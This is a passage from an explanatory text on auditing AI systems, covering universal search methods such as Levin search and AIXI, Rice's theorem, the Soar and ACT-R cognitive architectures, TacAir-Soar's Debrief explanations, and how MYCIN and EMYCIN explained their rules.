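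By this stage almost no search is left, mostly because Amarel himself had discovered facts about the puzzle and built them into the moves. He thought machines of the time could prove such facts and might soon be able to look for some of them, but he left open whether a picture that helps people would also help a machine.

An auditor who saw only the final program would find its three-step solution easy to read but would have to check that each large move was safe. The check is worth doing once because the same moves work for many sizes of puzzle. The auditor could also easily misjudge what the program leaves out. The later versions drop the original problem's safety rule for the boat, which is correct only under the assumption in Amarel's proof that there are equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals.

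Suppose someone reuses the program for four missionaries, two cannibals and a boat for three. When three missionaries and both cannibals are on the left, the program could send one missionary across with the two cannibals. This leaves two missionaries on the left and puts two of each on the right, so both banks are safe, but the missionary is outnumbered in the boat. Nothing in the trace would reveal the mistake, so the auditor would have to know why the program had no rule against being outnumbered in the boat and notice that the reason no longer applied.

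### Solvers that search through programs

Amarel put knowledge of the puzzle into its representation. Some theorists have instead asked what a solver could do if it knew almost nothing in advance but could run any program. In 1973, Leonid Levin described such a method for problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.

Levin search tries every program in some programming language, giving more time to shorter ones. In phase i, it runs each program p whose length ℓ(p) is at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it and stops if the answer is correct. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so programs that need more time eventually get it.

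If some program of length ℓ finds and checks a solution in t steps, the whole search takes fewer than about 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps, ignoring the time spent switching between programs. Levin search is therefore as fast as the best program for the problem, apart from a factor that does not depend on the problem's size. But this factor can be enormous. For a program of only 20 bits that takes 1,000 steps, the limit is about 4.2 billion steps. For a program of 100 bits, 2^ℓ alone exceeds 10^30.

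Marcus Hutter's algorithm of 2002 replaces the checker with a specification, which is a program that gives the right answers but may be hopelessly slow. The algorithm divides its time among three processes:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the specification within a stated time limit.
- It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the input it has to deal with, and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
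- It spends the remaining 80% running the best program found so far, for longer and longer stretches, until it gets an answer.

Hutter showed that for any program p with such a proof and a time limit t(x) on input x, the total time is at most 5t(x), plus a constant times the time needed to calculate t(x), plus another constant. The constants depend on p but not on x. They are far too large for the algorithm to be practical, because finding even a short proof by searching through all possible proofs takes an immense amount of time.

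AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown environment. In each cycle it chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions, and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. AIXI uses these weights to predict what would follow each action, assuming it also chooses its later actions optimally, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter also defined a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but its computing time still grows exponentially with the length limit.

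All three have an obvious place for the goal: the checker in Levin search, the specification in Hutter's algorithm, and the reward in AIXI. An auditor can learn more from some of these than from others. A checker for the jug puzzle might be a few readable lines. A specification is a program and may be difficult to understand. AIXI's formula contains only the instruction to maximise reward, which is the same for every task, and something outside the agent determines what earns that reward. If a person presses a button to reward AIXI for tidying a room, the formula refers only to the signal from the button.

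Finding the goal also reveals very little about the steps used to reach it. Levin search may return a correct answer from a program that nobody understands. Hutter's algorithm is better in one respect, because every program it runs other than the specification comes with a proof that its answers match the specification's. An auditor can rely on those answers without understanding how the program gets them, provided the specification is right and the proof system is sound.

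### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which limit how general one method can be. The main theorem concerns methods that look for a good option by testing options one at a time, without repeats. It implies that any two such methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

Three boxes that may each contain a prize illustrate the reason. There are eight possible arrangements. A search from left to right finds its first prize in the first box in four of them, in the second box in two and in the third box in one, and finds no prize in the remaining arrangement. A search from right to left, or in any other order, gives the same counts. Finding the first box empty provides no information about the others, because all the remaining arrangements are equally likely.

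The theorem depends on this way of averaging. If the prize were usually on the right, searching from the right would be better. The standard reply is that real problems have patterns, while most of the problems in the average have none. Suppose a table lists the value of every option in a problem. Of all possible tables of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. But a few sentences can describe the missionaries and cannibals puzzle for any number of people. Problems that people can describe so briefly are a tiny and unusual part of the set the theorem averages over.

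The reply is a convincing defence of general methods, but it also means that a method must suit the patterns in real problems to do well on them. In Levin search and AIXI, this fit comes from the preference for short programs. Which programs count as short depends on the programming language, so the choice of language is an assumption too, although it changes program length by at most a constant. In GPS, the assumption is that removing the hardest differences first makes the remaining problem easier. An auditor should look for such assumptions, because a method that worked well on one set of tasks may fail on others even if the program hasn't changed.

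### A computer is a common architecture too

The ordinary computer is the most serious objection to the claim that a common architecture makes systems easier to inspect. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any computation given the right program. Such a universal machine is a common architecture in the fullest sense, with fixed memory, a fixed control cycle and a fixed form for its instructions. Yet someone can understand a computer's processor completely and still have almost no idea whether the computer is playing chess or calculating wages.

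The shared design makes programs a little easier to inspect. A debugger, a tool for stopping a program and examining its memory, works on every program that runs on the same kind of machine. It can always find the next instruction and the contents of any memory cell. But it can't find the program's goal or reasoning steps, because the architecture doesn't require a program to store them in any particular place, or to have them at all.

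Better tools alone cannot solve this problem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program outputs for each input and some programs have it while others do not. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to "never prints the word DELETE" but not to "contains fewer than a thousand instructions," which depends on the program's text.

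The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever prints DELETE. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P on x with P's output hidden, and then prints DELETE. The new program prints DELETE if and only if P stops on x. The checker could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, which Turing showed is impossible.

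The theorem rules out a single audit procedure that takes any program and always gives a correct verdict on its behaviour. An auditor can still prove that a particular program never prints DELETE, and a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be useful. An auditor can also determine whether a program prints the word within its first thousand steps on a given input by running it.

A more fundamental reply is that auditors rarely need to deal with arbitrary programs. If a system has few enough states, a program can examine all of them, as it can with the jug puzzle's six states. Model checking, which a later section explains, extends this approach to much larger systems. Every real computer has a finite memory, so in principle its behaviour is decidable too, but this helps little in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than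 2,400 digits.

Designers can also restrict the programming language. If it allows only loops with a limit set in advance, every program stops, and an auditor can learn what a program does with any one input by running it. Running it may not show what it does with every input, because there can be infinitely many. Or designers can require developers to supply a proof with each program. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is not, so the developer does most of the work instead of the auditor.

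All these restrictions are useful because they limit what the content can be. In the earlier estimate of audit work, F + nc, a more permissive architecture generally raises c, the effort of checking one system's content, because it rules out fewer possibilities. In GPS, the auditor can compare a table of connections with a list of operators. In a universal computer, the content can be any program, so knowing the architecture does little to reduce the work. With Levin search, the auditor also has to wait, because the program that produces the answer is part of the content and nobody knows which program it will be until the search ends.

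A designer can keep the general method and restrict only what it searches through. For the jug puzzle, a solver could try sequences of the six pouring moves instead of all possible programs, and use the same test for one gallon in the large jug. Every answer would be a list of pours that an auditor could follow by hand, but the solver could solve only jug puzzles.

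## Soar, ACT-R and the attempt at a common model of the mind

The main successors of GPS are cognitive architectures, which add learning, long-term memory, perception and action to the search for a solution. Their designers also offer them as theories of the human mind. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used. Newell, Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s and presented it as an architecture for general intelligence in *Soar* (1987). *In Pursuit of Mind* traces several of its ideas, including the creation of subgoals during problem solving, to Newell's 1957 doctoral thesis. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R. Researchers use it mainly to model human behaviour, and use Soar mainly to build AI agents.

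Both architectures store skills as production rules, which have an "if" part and a "then" part. The "if" part tests working memory, which holds the current situation, the goals and any intermediate results. The "then" part changes working memory or starts an action.

### How Soar makes a decision

Many rule-based systems pick one matching rule and carry it out. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar instead chooses between operators, and that several rules contribute to each choice. If the task is to build a tower of blocks, one rule might propose moving a block onto the table, another might reject the move because the block is already part of the tower, and a third would send the command to the robot's arm if Soar selected the move.

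Some rules evaluate operators by creating preferences. A preference can mark an operator as better than or equal to another, as the best or worst available, or as unacceptable, or it can give the operator a number. Soar takes in new information and fires all the matching rules that describe the situation, propose operators or evaluate them. When no more of these rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. Other rules then apply it, and Soar sends out any commands.

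If the preferences don't settle the matter, Soar has reached an impasse. It creates a substate, a separate area of working memory in which it can work on the impasse with the same decision cycle. There are three main types:

| Impasse | What is missing | What Soar can learn by resolving it |
|---|---|---|
| No operator proposed | An idea of what to do | A rule that proposes an operator |
| Several operators proposed, with no clear winner | A reason to choose between them | A rule that evaluates an operator |
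| Operator selected but not completed | A way to carry it out | A rule that applies an operator |

An inspector can therefore use the type of impasse to infer roughly what knowledge the agent lacked. The third type is ambiguous because it also occurs when the agent knows what to do and is waiting for a slow action to finish.

### An impasse in the jug puzzle

Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial on planning and learning, uses a three-gallon and a five-gallon jug. The same method works for the earlier puzzle of getting one gallon into a two-gallon jug. One possible run goes like this:

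1. Both jugs are empty, so the state is (0,0). Rules propose filling the large jug and filling the small jug, but no rule prefers either. Soar creates a substate that records the tie and the two operators.
2. In the substate, rules propose evaluating each operator. The order doesn't matter, so Soar picks one at random, say "fill the small jug".
3. Soar makes a copy of the jugs in a further substate and fills the small one, which gives (0,1). It can't yet tell whether this is good, so it continues from there. It could now fill the large jug, empty the small one or pour the small one into the large one, and it has another tie to resolve.
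4. Suppose it tries emptying the small jug first. This leads back to (0,0), a state it is already considering, so it rejects the operator. It then tries pouring and gets (1,0), which matches the goal. It marks pouring as the best operator, and the tie is broken.
5. The success passes up to the first substate, where Soar marks "fill the small jug" as best. It fills the real small jug and deletes the substates.

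At the deepest point, Soar has five states, the top state and four substates. Someone inspecting it then could list them all and see why Soar had created each one.

The tie also shows that the agent has detected a gap in its own knowledge. In an earlier version of the tutorial program, the rules marked all operators as equally good, and Soar chose at random without an impasse. The tutorial advises using that marking only when the operators are known to be equally good, and omitting it when nobody knows which is better. An inspector can then tell whether the agent treated the operators as equally good or lacked the knowledge to choose between them.

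### How Soar learns a rule

Soar has now filled the small jug, but without learning it would face the same tie at (0,1) and have to search again. Chunking prevents this by turning the work done in a substate into a new rule.

Chunking starts with the result, here the preference for pouring. It finds the rule that created the preference and the items that this rule tested. If an item was already present outside the substate, it becomes a condition of the new rule. If it existed only inside, chunking finds the rule that created it and traces that rule back in the same way. In this example, chunking traces the preference back to the success, then to the pour, and then to the contents of the jugs before the pour. The new rule is roughly that if the large jug is empty, the small jug holds one gallon, the goal is one gallon in the large jug, and pouring the small jug into the large one is a proposed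 operator, then that operator is best. The rule also applies to the real jugs, so Soar now pours without first evaluating the move in a substate.

A developer can have Soar print each new rule as it forms and trace it to the substate that produced it. This is an advantage over a system whose learning leaves only changed numbers. But a rule with a clear origin can still be wrong, as the missionaries and cannibals example in the Soar tutorial shows.

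In that example, two missionaries and two cannibals are on the right bank with the boat. Soar correctly rejects sending one missionary back alone, because the cannibals would outnumber the missionary left behind. But the rule it learns rejects any move that takes one missionary to the left, even if a cannibal goes too. The puzzle's sixth crossing takes one of each, so the faulty rule can make Soar stop there.

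The cause was a programmer's rule for moving people, which handled missionaries and cannibals separately and never checked whether anyone else was in the boat. The rule learned through chunking therefore lacked that check too. The fix was to make the programmer's rule test how many kinds of passenger were moving. An inspector who read only the learned rule could notice that it was too broad, but would have to trace it back to the programmer's rule to find out why.

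Laird reports that a new version of chunking produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate and not too general. The rules can still inherit errors from that reasoning. The tutorial's other example is a rule of thumb that prefers states with more people on the far bank. It speeds up the search when chunking is off but worsens performance when chunking is on, because Soar turns the rule's occasional mistakes into permanent preferences.

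### What an inspector can find in Soar

Soar supports the location premise well for decisions, because proposed operators, preferences and impasses have fixed forms that an inspector can look for in any Soar agent. Goals are less uniform because, according to Laird, Soar has no predefined structure for them in working memory. The jug program stores its goal under the label "desired" because the tutorial's ready-made evaluation rules read it from there. Another team could build the goal into the conditions of a rule, leaving no separate item for an inspector to look up. Much of the benefit therefore comes from shared programming conventions, which the architecture does not enforce.

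The causal premise holds more firmly, as it did for GPS, because the decision procedure uses the same preferences that an inspector reads.

Soar's records are less durable than those of GPS, which never erased a goal. When an impasse ends, Soar deletes everything in the substate except its results. Its episodic memory automatically saves a snapshot after every decision, but only of the top state. To see the reasoning in the substates, an inspector has to record it as it happens.

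Learning also shortens the trace. A new agent searches through four substates before it fills the small jug, while a practised one acts at once. The practised agent may be just as easy to audit if the inspector has its learned rules and knows where they came from. Without that information, the trace records its choice but almost none of the reasoning behind it.

Soar also uses numbers that come without a stated reason. Some rules assign an operator a number for the reward the agent expects from it, and reinforcement learning adjusts these numbers with experience. They influence a decision only when the other preferences don't settle it. A robot can therefore have a written rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and an inspector can check that rule without interpreting the learned numbers. The inspector still has to check that the robot recognises a likely collision.

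### ACT-R and its numbers

ACT-R is stricter than Soar about where information is held. Its working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each belonging to a module such as vision, movement or memory. Each buffer holds one item with labelled slots, which ACT-R calls a chunk, although in Soar a chunk is a learned rule. Many agents have a goal buffer, so an inspector knows where to look for the current goal. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* notes that many ACT-R agents also have task-specific buffers. An inspector would have to learn these separately.

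Rules can test only what is in the buffers, and ACT-R fires one rule at a time. To add 3 and 4, one rule might match the problem in the goal buffer and request the answer from long-term memory. When the answer arrives in the memory buffer, another rule could copy it to the goal buffer. If several facts or several rules fit, ACT-R uses numerical values to choose between them.

For facts, the number is activation. The standard equation for fact i is:

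Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ + noise, where Bᵢ = ln(Σₖ tₖ^(−d))

Here tₖ is the time since the kth use of the fact, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Bᵢ is high for facts that the agent has used often or recently. The middle term represents context, where Wⱼ is the weight of an item j currently in a buffer and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its association with the fact.

Suppose an agent remembers an old and a new room for a weekly meeting. It used its memory of the old room 400, 900 and 1,600 seconds ago, and learned about the new room 100 seconds ago. For the old room, the sum is 0.050 + 0.033 + 0.025 = 0.108, so B is about −2.22. For the new room, the sum is 0.1 and B is about −2.30. If the context favours neither and both are active enough for the agent to recall them, the out-of-date memory has a slight advantage.

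Because of the noise, the stronger candidate wins with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−D/(√2·s))), where D is its lead and s sets the amount of noise. With s at 0.25, the agent recalls the old room about 56% of the time. If it waits another five minutes without using either memory, this rises to about 84%, because the single recent use loses its advantage as it ages.

For rules, the number is utility, which ACT-R adjusts after each reward:

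U(new) = U(old) + α(R − U(old))

R is the reward minus the time since the rule fired, and α is the learning rate, usually 0.2. If a rule has a utility of 5 and a reward of 12 arrives two seconds after it fires, R is 10 and the new utility is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. With s at 0.5, ACT-R would now choose this rule about 80% of the time over a competing rule that still has a utility of 5. Before the reward, it would have chosen each rule half the time.

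An inspector with access to the software can read all these numbers and reconstruct how they arose. This history and arithmetic explain why the agent recalled the old room, but none of the numbers represents a reason to believe that the meeting is still there. Utility is even harder to interpret, because a reward changes the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward, including rules that contributed nothing. A useless rule could gain a high utility by often firing shortly before a useful one.

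The agent itself has even less access. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* explains that in both architectures, an agent's rules can't test or directly change the numbers that the architecture keeps about the agent's facts and rules. An ACT-R agent can notice that a memory was slow to arrive, but can't look up its activation. If someone asked the agent why it went to the old room, it could report the memory it had retrieved, but not why it had retrieved that memory instead of the other.

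ACT-R also learns new rules by combining two that fire in succession. The two rules for adding 3 and 4 could become a single rule that answers 7 without retrieving the fact from memory. The new rule starts with a low utility that repetition must raise before the rule takes over, whereas a new Soar rule is available immediately, so an inspector has more time to notice a bad rule in ACT-R. But once the new rule takes over, the trace no longer contains the fact behind the answer, and correcting that fact in memory wouldn't correct the rule.

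### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a standard model of the mind, which they later called the Common Model of Cognition, to set out what they thought researchers broadly agreed on. In this model, a mind has separate modules for perception, movement, facts and skills, which communicate mainly through working memory. It selects one action at a time, about every 50 milliseconds in people, and complex behaviour comes from many such cycles, with no separate module for planning. The mind stores facts and skills as symbols with numbers attached, and learns both gradually as it acts.

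The common model leaves open whether the basic unit of skill is a single rule, as in ACT-R, or an operator with several rules, as in Soar. It also omits Soar's impasses and substates, the features that most help an inspector follow deliberation. The agreement also didn't cover emotion or thinking about one's own thinking. Kralik, in *Architectural Design of Mind and Brain from an Evolutionary Perspective*, argues that an accurate model needs specialised systems for matters such as food, threats and social life, and proposes nine levels of control based on the order in which they evolved.

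The paper compared its model with ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, which Rosenbloom had developed. The comparison was a useful check on the wording but a weak test of the model, because similarities between these three architectures had led to the model.

A 2021 brain-imaging study by Andrea Stocco and colleagues was more independent, although the model's three authors took part. Using scans of 200 people doing seven tasks, the team matched each module to a brain region and estimated how activity in one region influenced activity in the others. The Common Model's pattern of connections fitted the data better than six alternatives in every task. This supports the broad layout, at least against those alternatives. It can't show that a brain region contains anything like the symbols in a Soar agent's working memory, and it has no direct bearing on whether a machine with this layout is easier to audit.

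The finding most relevant to an auditor comes from *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, which concludes that there is no automatic or even straightforward way to convert a program from one architecture to the other, although both fit the common model. ACT-R agents have to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and fetching them back, while Soar agents can keep them in working memory. An inspector trained on Soar would know to look for working memory and rules in ACT-R but would find no substates, and a tool that lists substates would return nothing. The premise that inspection skills and tools transfer is much more plausible between two Soar agents than between agents built on different architectures that share a general model.

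### TacAir-Soar and its debriefings

The jug puzzle needs only a handful of rules, so TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot, is a better test of whether Soar's structure still helps in a large system. By the late 1990s it had more than 5,000 rules. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* reports that it could fly most of the American military's fixed-wing missions and accept new orders in flight. TacAir-Soar took part in a 48-hour military exercise in 1997.

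A full trace of such a pilot would be too long for most people to use. In 1994, a program called Debrief let TacAir-Soar describe and justify its decisions in English and diagrams. It summarised the pilot's actions, such as detecting that the sideways distance to the target was wrong, selecting a missile, and starting a manoeuvre to get within range. Users could then ask why the pilot had made a decision and what it might have done in a slightly different situation.

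Debrief recalled the situation in which the pilot had made the decision, changed parts of it, and ran the decision again, rather than just translating the rules that had fired. If the pilot chose a different missile when the target was further away, for example, distance had been a factor. Laird notes that Soar agents have no explicit model of their own abilities but can work out what they would do in a given situation, and Debrief used this ability.

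This is much better evidence for the causal premise than a fluent account of the agent's reasons, because each explanation rests on a small experiment with the agent's own rules. But the method can miss causes. If the distance and the fuel level were each enough to make the pilot turn back, changing only one would make no difference, and both might look irrelevant. An agent that has learned new rules since the mission may also decide differently in the replay than it would have at the time.

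The reasons such a program can give are also limited. It may determine that the pilot prefers a certain distance from its target, but the tactical argument for that distance may be known only to the experts who advised the programmers. GPS similarly had a ranking of differences without the reasons behind it.

Being able to answer these questions doesn't prove that the answers helped anyone. Testing that would require a comparison, for example between instructors who used Debrief to look for planted mistakes in a pilot's tactics and instructors who had only the trace. The size of Soar's memories also makes them harder to inspect. Laird reports that they have held millions and even tens of millions of rules, facts and episodes while still working in real time. A machine can search that many items quickly, but a person who spent one second on each of ten million items would need almost four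 months of nonstop reading.

### Adding language models

Writing thousands of rules by hand is slow, and some recent work has language models write them instead. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules. The model may be opaque, but it produces ordinary Soar rules that a person can read, test and delete. An auditor could therefore check the finished agent without understanding the language model, provided the model plays no part in the agent's decisions once the rules are in place.

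The saving may be smaller than it seems. The rule that blocked the sixth crossing was readable but wrong, and a language model can write such rules much faster than people can check them. If rules become easier to write, there will probably be more of them, which means more work for the auditor.

Other projects move knowledge in the opposite direction. LLM-ACTR, one of the systems covered in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026), trains a language model on information about ACT-R's decisions. The model may come to decide more like ACT-R, but what it has learned is in its weights, so an inspector has no buffers or rules to read.

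There is still little evidence that either approach makes inspection easier. Fan and Lan compare older architectures with modern agents on features such as how they store information, recover from failure and learn, and grade how fully the modern systems reproduce each mechanism. They don't measure whether people can understand the systems. The argument that generated Soar rules are easier to inspect rests mainly on their format. In a direct test, auditors would inspect two agents that performed equally well, one running on generated rules and the other on a language model alone, and researchers would compare how many planted faults the auditors found in each and how long it took.

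## Expert systems: when a uniform rule format explains a decision and when it does not

Expert systems are programs that give specialist advice by applying rules that human experts helped write. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. The group later removed the medical rules and used the rest of the program, which they called EMYCIN, as a shell for building advice systems in other fields. Every system built on EMYCIN had the same inference engine and explanation facility, so EMYCIN was an early practical test of whether a common architecture makes systems easier to inspect.

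### Backward chaining

Soar and ACT-R fire rules that match the current situation. MYCIN works backwards from a goal, which is called backward chaining. To identify an organism, for example, it collects the rules that draw conclusions about an organism's identity and tries them one at a time. If it can't yet settle one of a rule's conditions, settling that condition becomes a new goal, and the program collects the rules for it. When it needs a fact for which it has no rules, such as a laboratory result, it prompts the doctor for it.

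When MYCIN sets a new goal to check a rule's condition, the goal is often broader than the condition. If a rule applies only to bacterial meningitis, MYCIN tries all its rules for determining the kind of meningitis, including those for viral and fungal forms. A doctor may therefore have to answer a question about viruses while MYCIN is checking whether the bacterial rule applies.

### Answering WHY and HOW

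MYCIN recorded its work in a history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in detail in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node was a goal, with the question the program asked or the rules it tried. For each rule, the tree recorded whether it succeeded and, if not, why. GPS kept a similar tree of goals, but MYCIN's users could query its tree during a consultation. The command WHY moved up the tree from the current question to the goals it served, and HOW moved down to the evidence.

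In one consultation, Question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The program had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, was gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and could grow with or without oxygen. The doctor then used four commands:

| Command | Where the program looked | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | One step up | Rule 037 needs the answer. If such an organism did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. |
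| WHY, a second time | Another step up | Rule 003 needs the family in order to work out which organism it is. |
| HOW, about oxygen | One step down | Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism grows with or without oxygen, and 0.2 that it grows only without it. |
| HOW, about the stain | One step down | The doctor gave this result in answer to Question 11. |

Doctors could also ask MYCIN why it had not reached a conclusion. When one asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN listed Rule 033, the only rule that could have led it to conclude streptococcus, and reported that the rule required a round organism. Because the answer listed every relevant rule, a specialist had a chance of noticing that one was missing. In GPS, a missing entry in the table of connections showed up in the trace only as a failed search.

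These answers support the causal premise. MYCIN's programmers built the rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, and the program generates the printed rule from the same code that the interpreter runs. The English is therefore less likely to misrepresent the working rule than GPS's printed phrases were to misrepresent its internal symbols, or than a language model's written reasoning is to misrepresent its computation. But the routines that answer questions rely on programmers' built-in assumptions about the interpreter instead of reading its code. If someone changed how the interpreter tried rules without updating these routines, MYCIN could give wrong explanations that looked just like correct ones.

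### What doctors wanted and what researchers tested

MYCIN's designers expected doctors to reject advice that came without reasons. *Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter on the project's history, reports that a later survey of 200 physicians confirmed this and found that high-quality explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey is good evidence of what doctors wanted, but it didn't test whether MYCIN's explanations helped them understand a decision or notice a mistake.

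In the best-known evaluation of MYCIN, Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists in 1979 to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which came from the program and which from doctors. MYCIN received an acceptability rating of 65%, while five specialists from Stanford's faculty received between 42.5% and 62.5%. The judges assessed only the treatments, so the study did not measure how well WHY and HOW worked. Later user studies of agents with explicit goals asked people to assess explanations.

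### EMYCIN in other fields

The first attempt to replace MYCIN's medical rules began in autumn 1974, when Bill van Melle used a Pontiac service manual to write fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn. One rule recommends replacing the relay if the horn is silent, the relay clicks when someone presses the button, and a test lamp connected to a particular terminal stays dark. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that the attempt worked but exposed shortcuts in the supposedly general code, such as using "organism" in places to mean "cause".

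Van Melle's *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (1979) reports systems in several areas of medicine and one in engineering. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes the engineering system, SACON, and a medical one, CLOT.

| System | Task | Rules | Certainty factors (numbers for strength of evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car horn | Find the fault in a horn circuit | 15 | Not needed |
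| SACON | Choose a method for simulating how a structure behaves under load | 170 | Not used |
| CLOT | Identify disorders of blood clotting | 63 | Used |

According to Bennett and Engelmore, both systems used the existing facilities for consultation, explanation and question answering without significant reprogramming. SACON revealed a few places where the designers had assumed a medical task, notably in the wording of prompts and advice. Apart from that, an engineer asking about a Boeing 747 wing could use the same commands as a doctor asking about a blood culture.

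Some checking tools also carried over. EMYCIN checked whether each new rule duplicated or overlapped with existing ones, which uncovered typing mistakes and errors of logic in the larger rule sets. Such a tool can work in any field because it relies only on the form of the rules.

This is fairly strong support for the transfer premise, and stronger than any that Soar and ACT-R provide for each other. But it comes from the systems' builders, and the tasks were similar in that each system gathered facts about a case and chose from a list of possible answers. SACON chose among 36 classes of analysis and CLOT among 13 diagnoses. Even with the shared design, most of the work was on each system's content. Bennett and Engelmore estimate that each SACON rule took about four hours on average to formulate and implement, and an auditor would still have had to check all 170 rules.

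The shell's limitations also carried over. One SACON rule predicts metal fatigue if, among other conditions, a measure of stress is above 0.9 and the load will be applied between 1,000 and 10,000 times. WHY could show an engineer this rule and the goal it served, but not why the threshold was 0.9 rather than 0.8, because nobody had recorded the reason.

### What the uniform format concealed

The same problem became obvious when William Clancey tried to teach medical students the experts' knowledge with GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's existing rules and explanations. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports that much of what a student needed was not explicit in the rules. The rule writers had used the same format for several purposes, and nothing in a rule indicated which purpose each part served.

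Rule 535 is a good example. It concludes that the organism causing a patient's meningitis might be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2), provided that five conditions hold:

| Condition | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection is meningitis | Helps set the order of the diagnosis |
| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available | Limits the rule to cases without direct evidence of the organism |
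| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | Helps set the order of the diagnosis |
| 4. The patient is over 17 | Prevents an unnecessary question |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | Provides the evidence for these organisms |

MYCIN checks the five conditions from top to bottom, so their order affects what it asks, even though all five have to be true and could logically come in any order. If the last two were reversed, it would ask whether a small child was an alcoholic before checking the child's age. The age condition is a social assumption, not a medical fact about the infection, and Clancey suggests giving it a certainty factor because it isn't true by definition. As written, the rule doesn't apply to a sixteen-year-old who drinks heavily. A reader who took all five conditions for medical evidence might conclude that alcoholism leads to different infections in adults and teenagers.

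Conditions 1 and 3 contain part of MYCIN's diagnostic strategy. Because of their order, the program establishes that the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then looks for particular bacteria. Clancey found the same progression from general to specific across the whole rule set, but he had to draw a tree of all the goals and work out the order in which the program would settle them, because nobody had written the strategy down in one place.

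Some of the order in which MYCIN asks questions is accidental. It tries rules in the order of their numbers, which depend only on when someone entered them. Because it tries Rule 535 before Rule 543, it asks about alcoholism before steroids. An inspector therefore can't tell from the consultation whether a doctor intended one question to precede another.

These findings weaken the location premise. MYCIN's goals, rules and conclusions are in known places, but its strategy is spread across the order of conditions in many rules, where it looks the same as the medical evidence. To learn the purpose of some conditions, Clancey had to spend many hours with the doctors who wrote them, and an outside auditor might not have had that opportunity.

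MYCIN's certainty factors are also hard to interpret. Suppose Rule 535, which contributes 0.2 for *E. coli*, applies to a patient who also takes steroids, which contribute 0.4 under Rule 543. MYCIN combines two positive factors a and b with the formula a + b(1 − a), so the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. Clancey explains that the factors in such rules generally mix probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider the organism when choosing treatment. A doctor could therefore reproduce the calculation and still not know how likely *E. coli* was, because 0.52 does not necessarily mean a 52% chance.

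Even ordinary words became less clear as MYCIN's rule base grew. "Significance", for example, came to refer both to evidence of infection and to cultures free of contamination. The program still performed well, because its rules only had to connect the data to the right conclusions. MYCIN therefore only partly supports the legibility premise. Its rules are in readable English, but a person can understand every word of a rule and still misunderstand its purpose.

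Clancey credits the uniform format with making MYCIN quick to build and test, and points out that explicit rules let other people examine and improve the knowledge in them. His own study depended on the rules being explicit.

### Trace and justification

MYCIN could provide a trace, or record of what it did, but not a justification, or reason to believe that what it did was right. Clancey illustrates the difference with a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. A trace can show that the program rejected the drug because the patient was six. The justification is that tetracycline accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules do not contain this information.

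Someone who knows the reason for the rule can judge when to break it. If a child is likely to die from an infection and no other drug will work, discoloured teeth are a minor concern. Knowing the reason also helps a reader check the details. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), a later recollection, gives the age in the rule as seven, and nothing in either version would tell a reader which age is correct. Wallis and Shortliffe found that a rule for combining two antibiotics similarly leaves out the fact that the drugs reinforce each other against certain serious infections.

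Experts did not always know the reasons for the rules they followed. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify their rules, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. They had learned which conclusions to draw from which findings without having to think through the causes each time. Even a complete record of an expert's conscious reasoning would not include a justification for such a rule.

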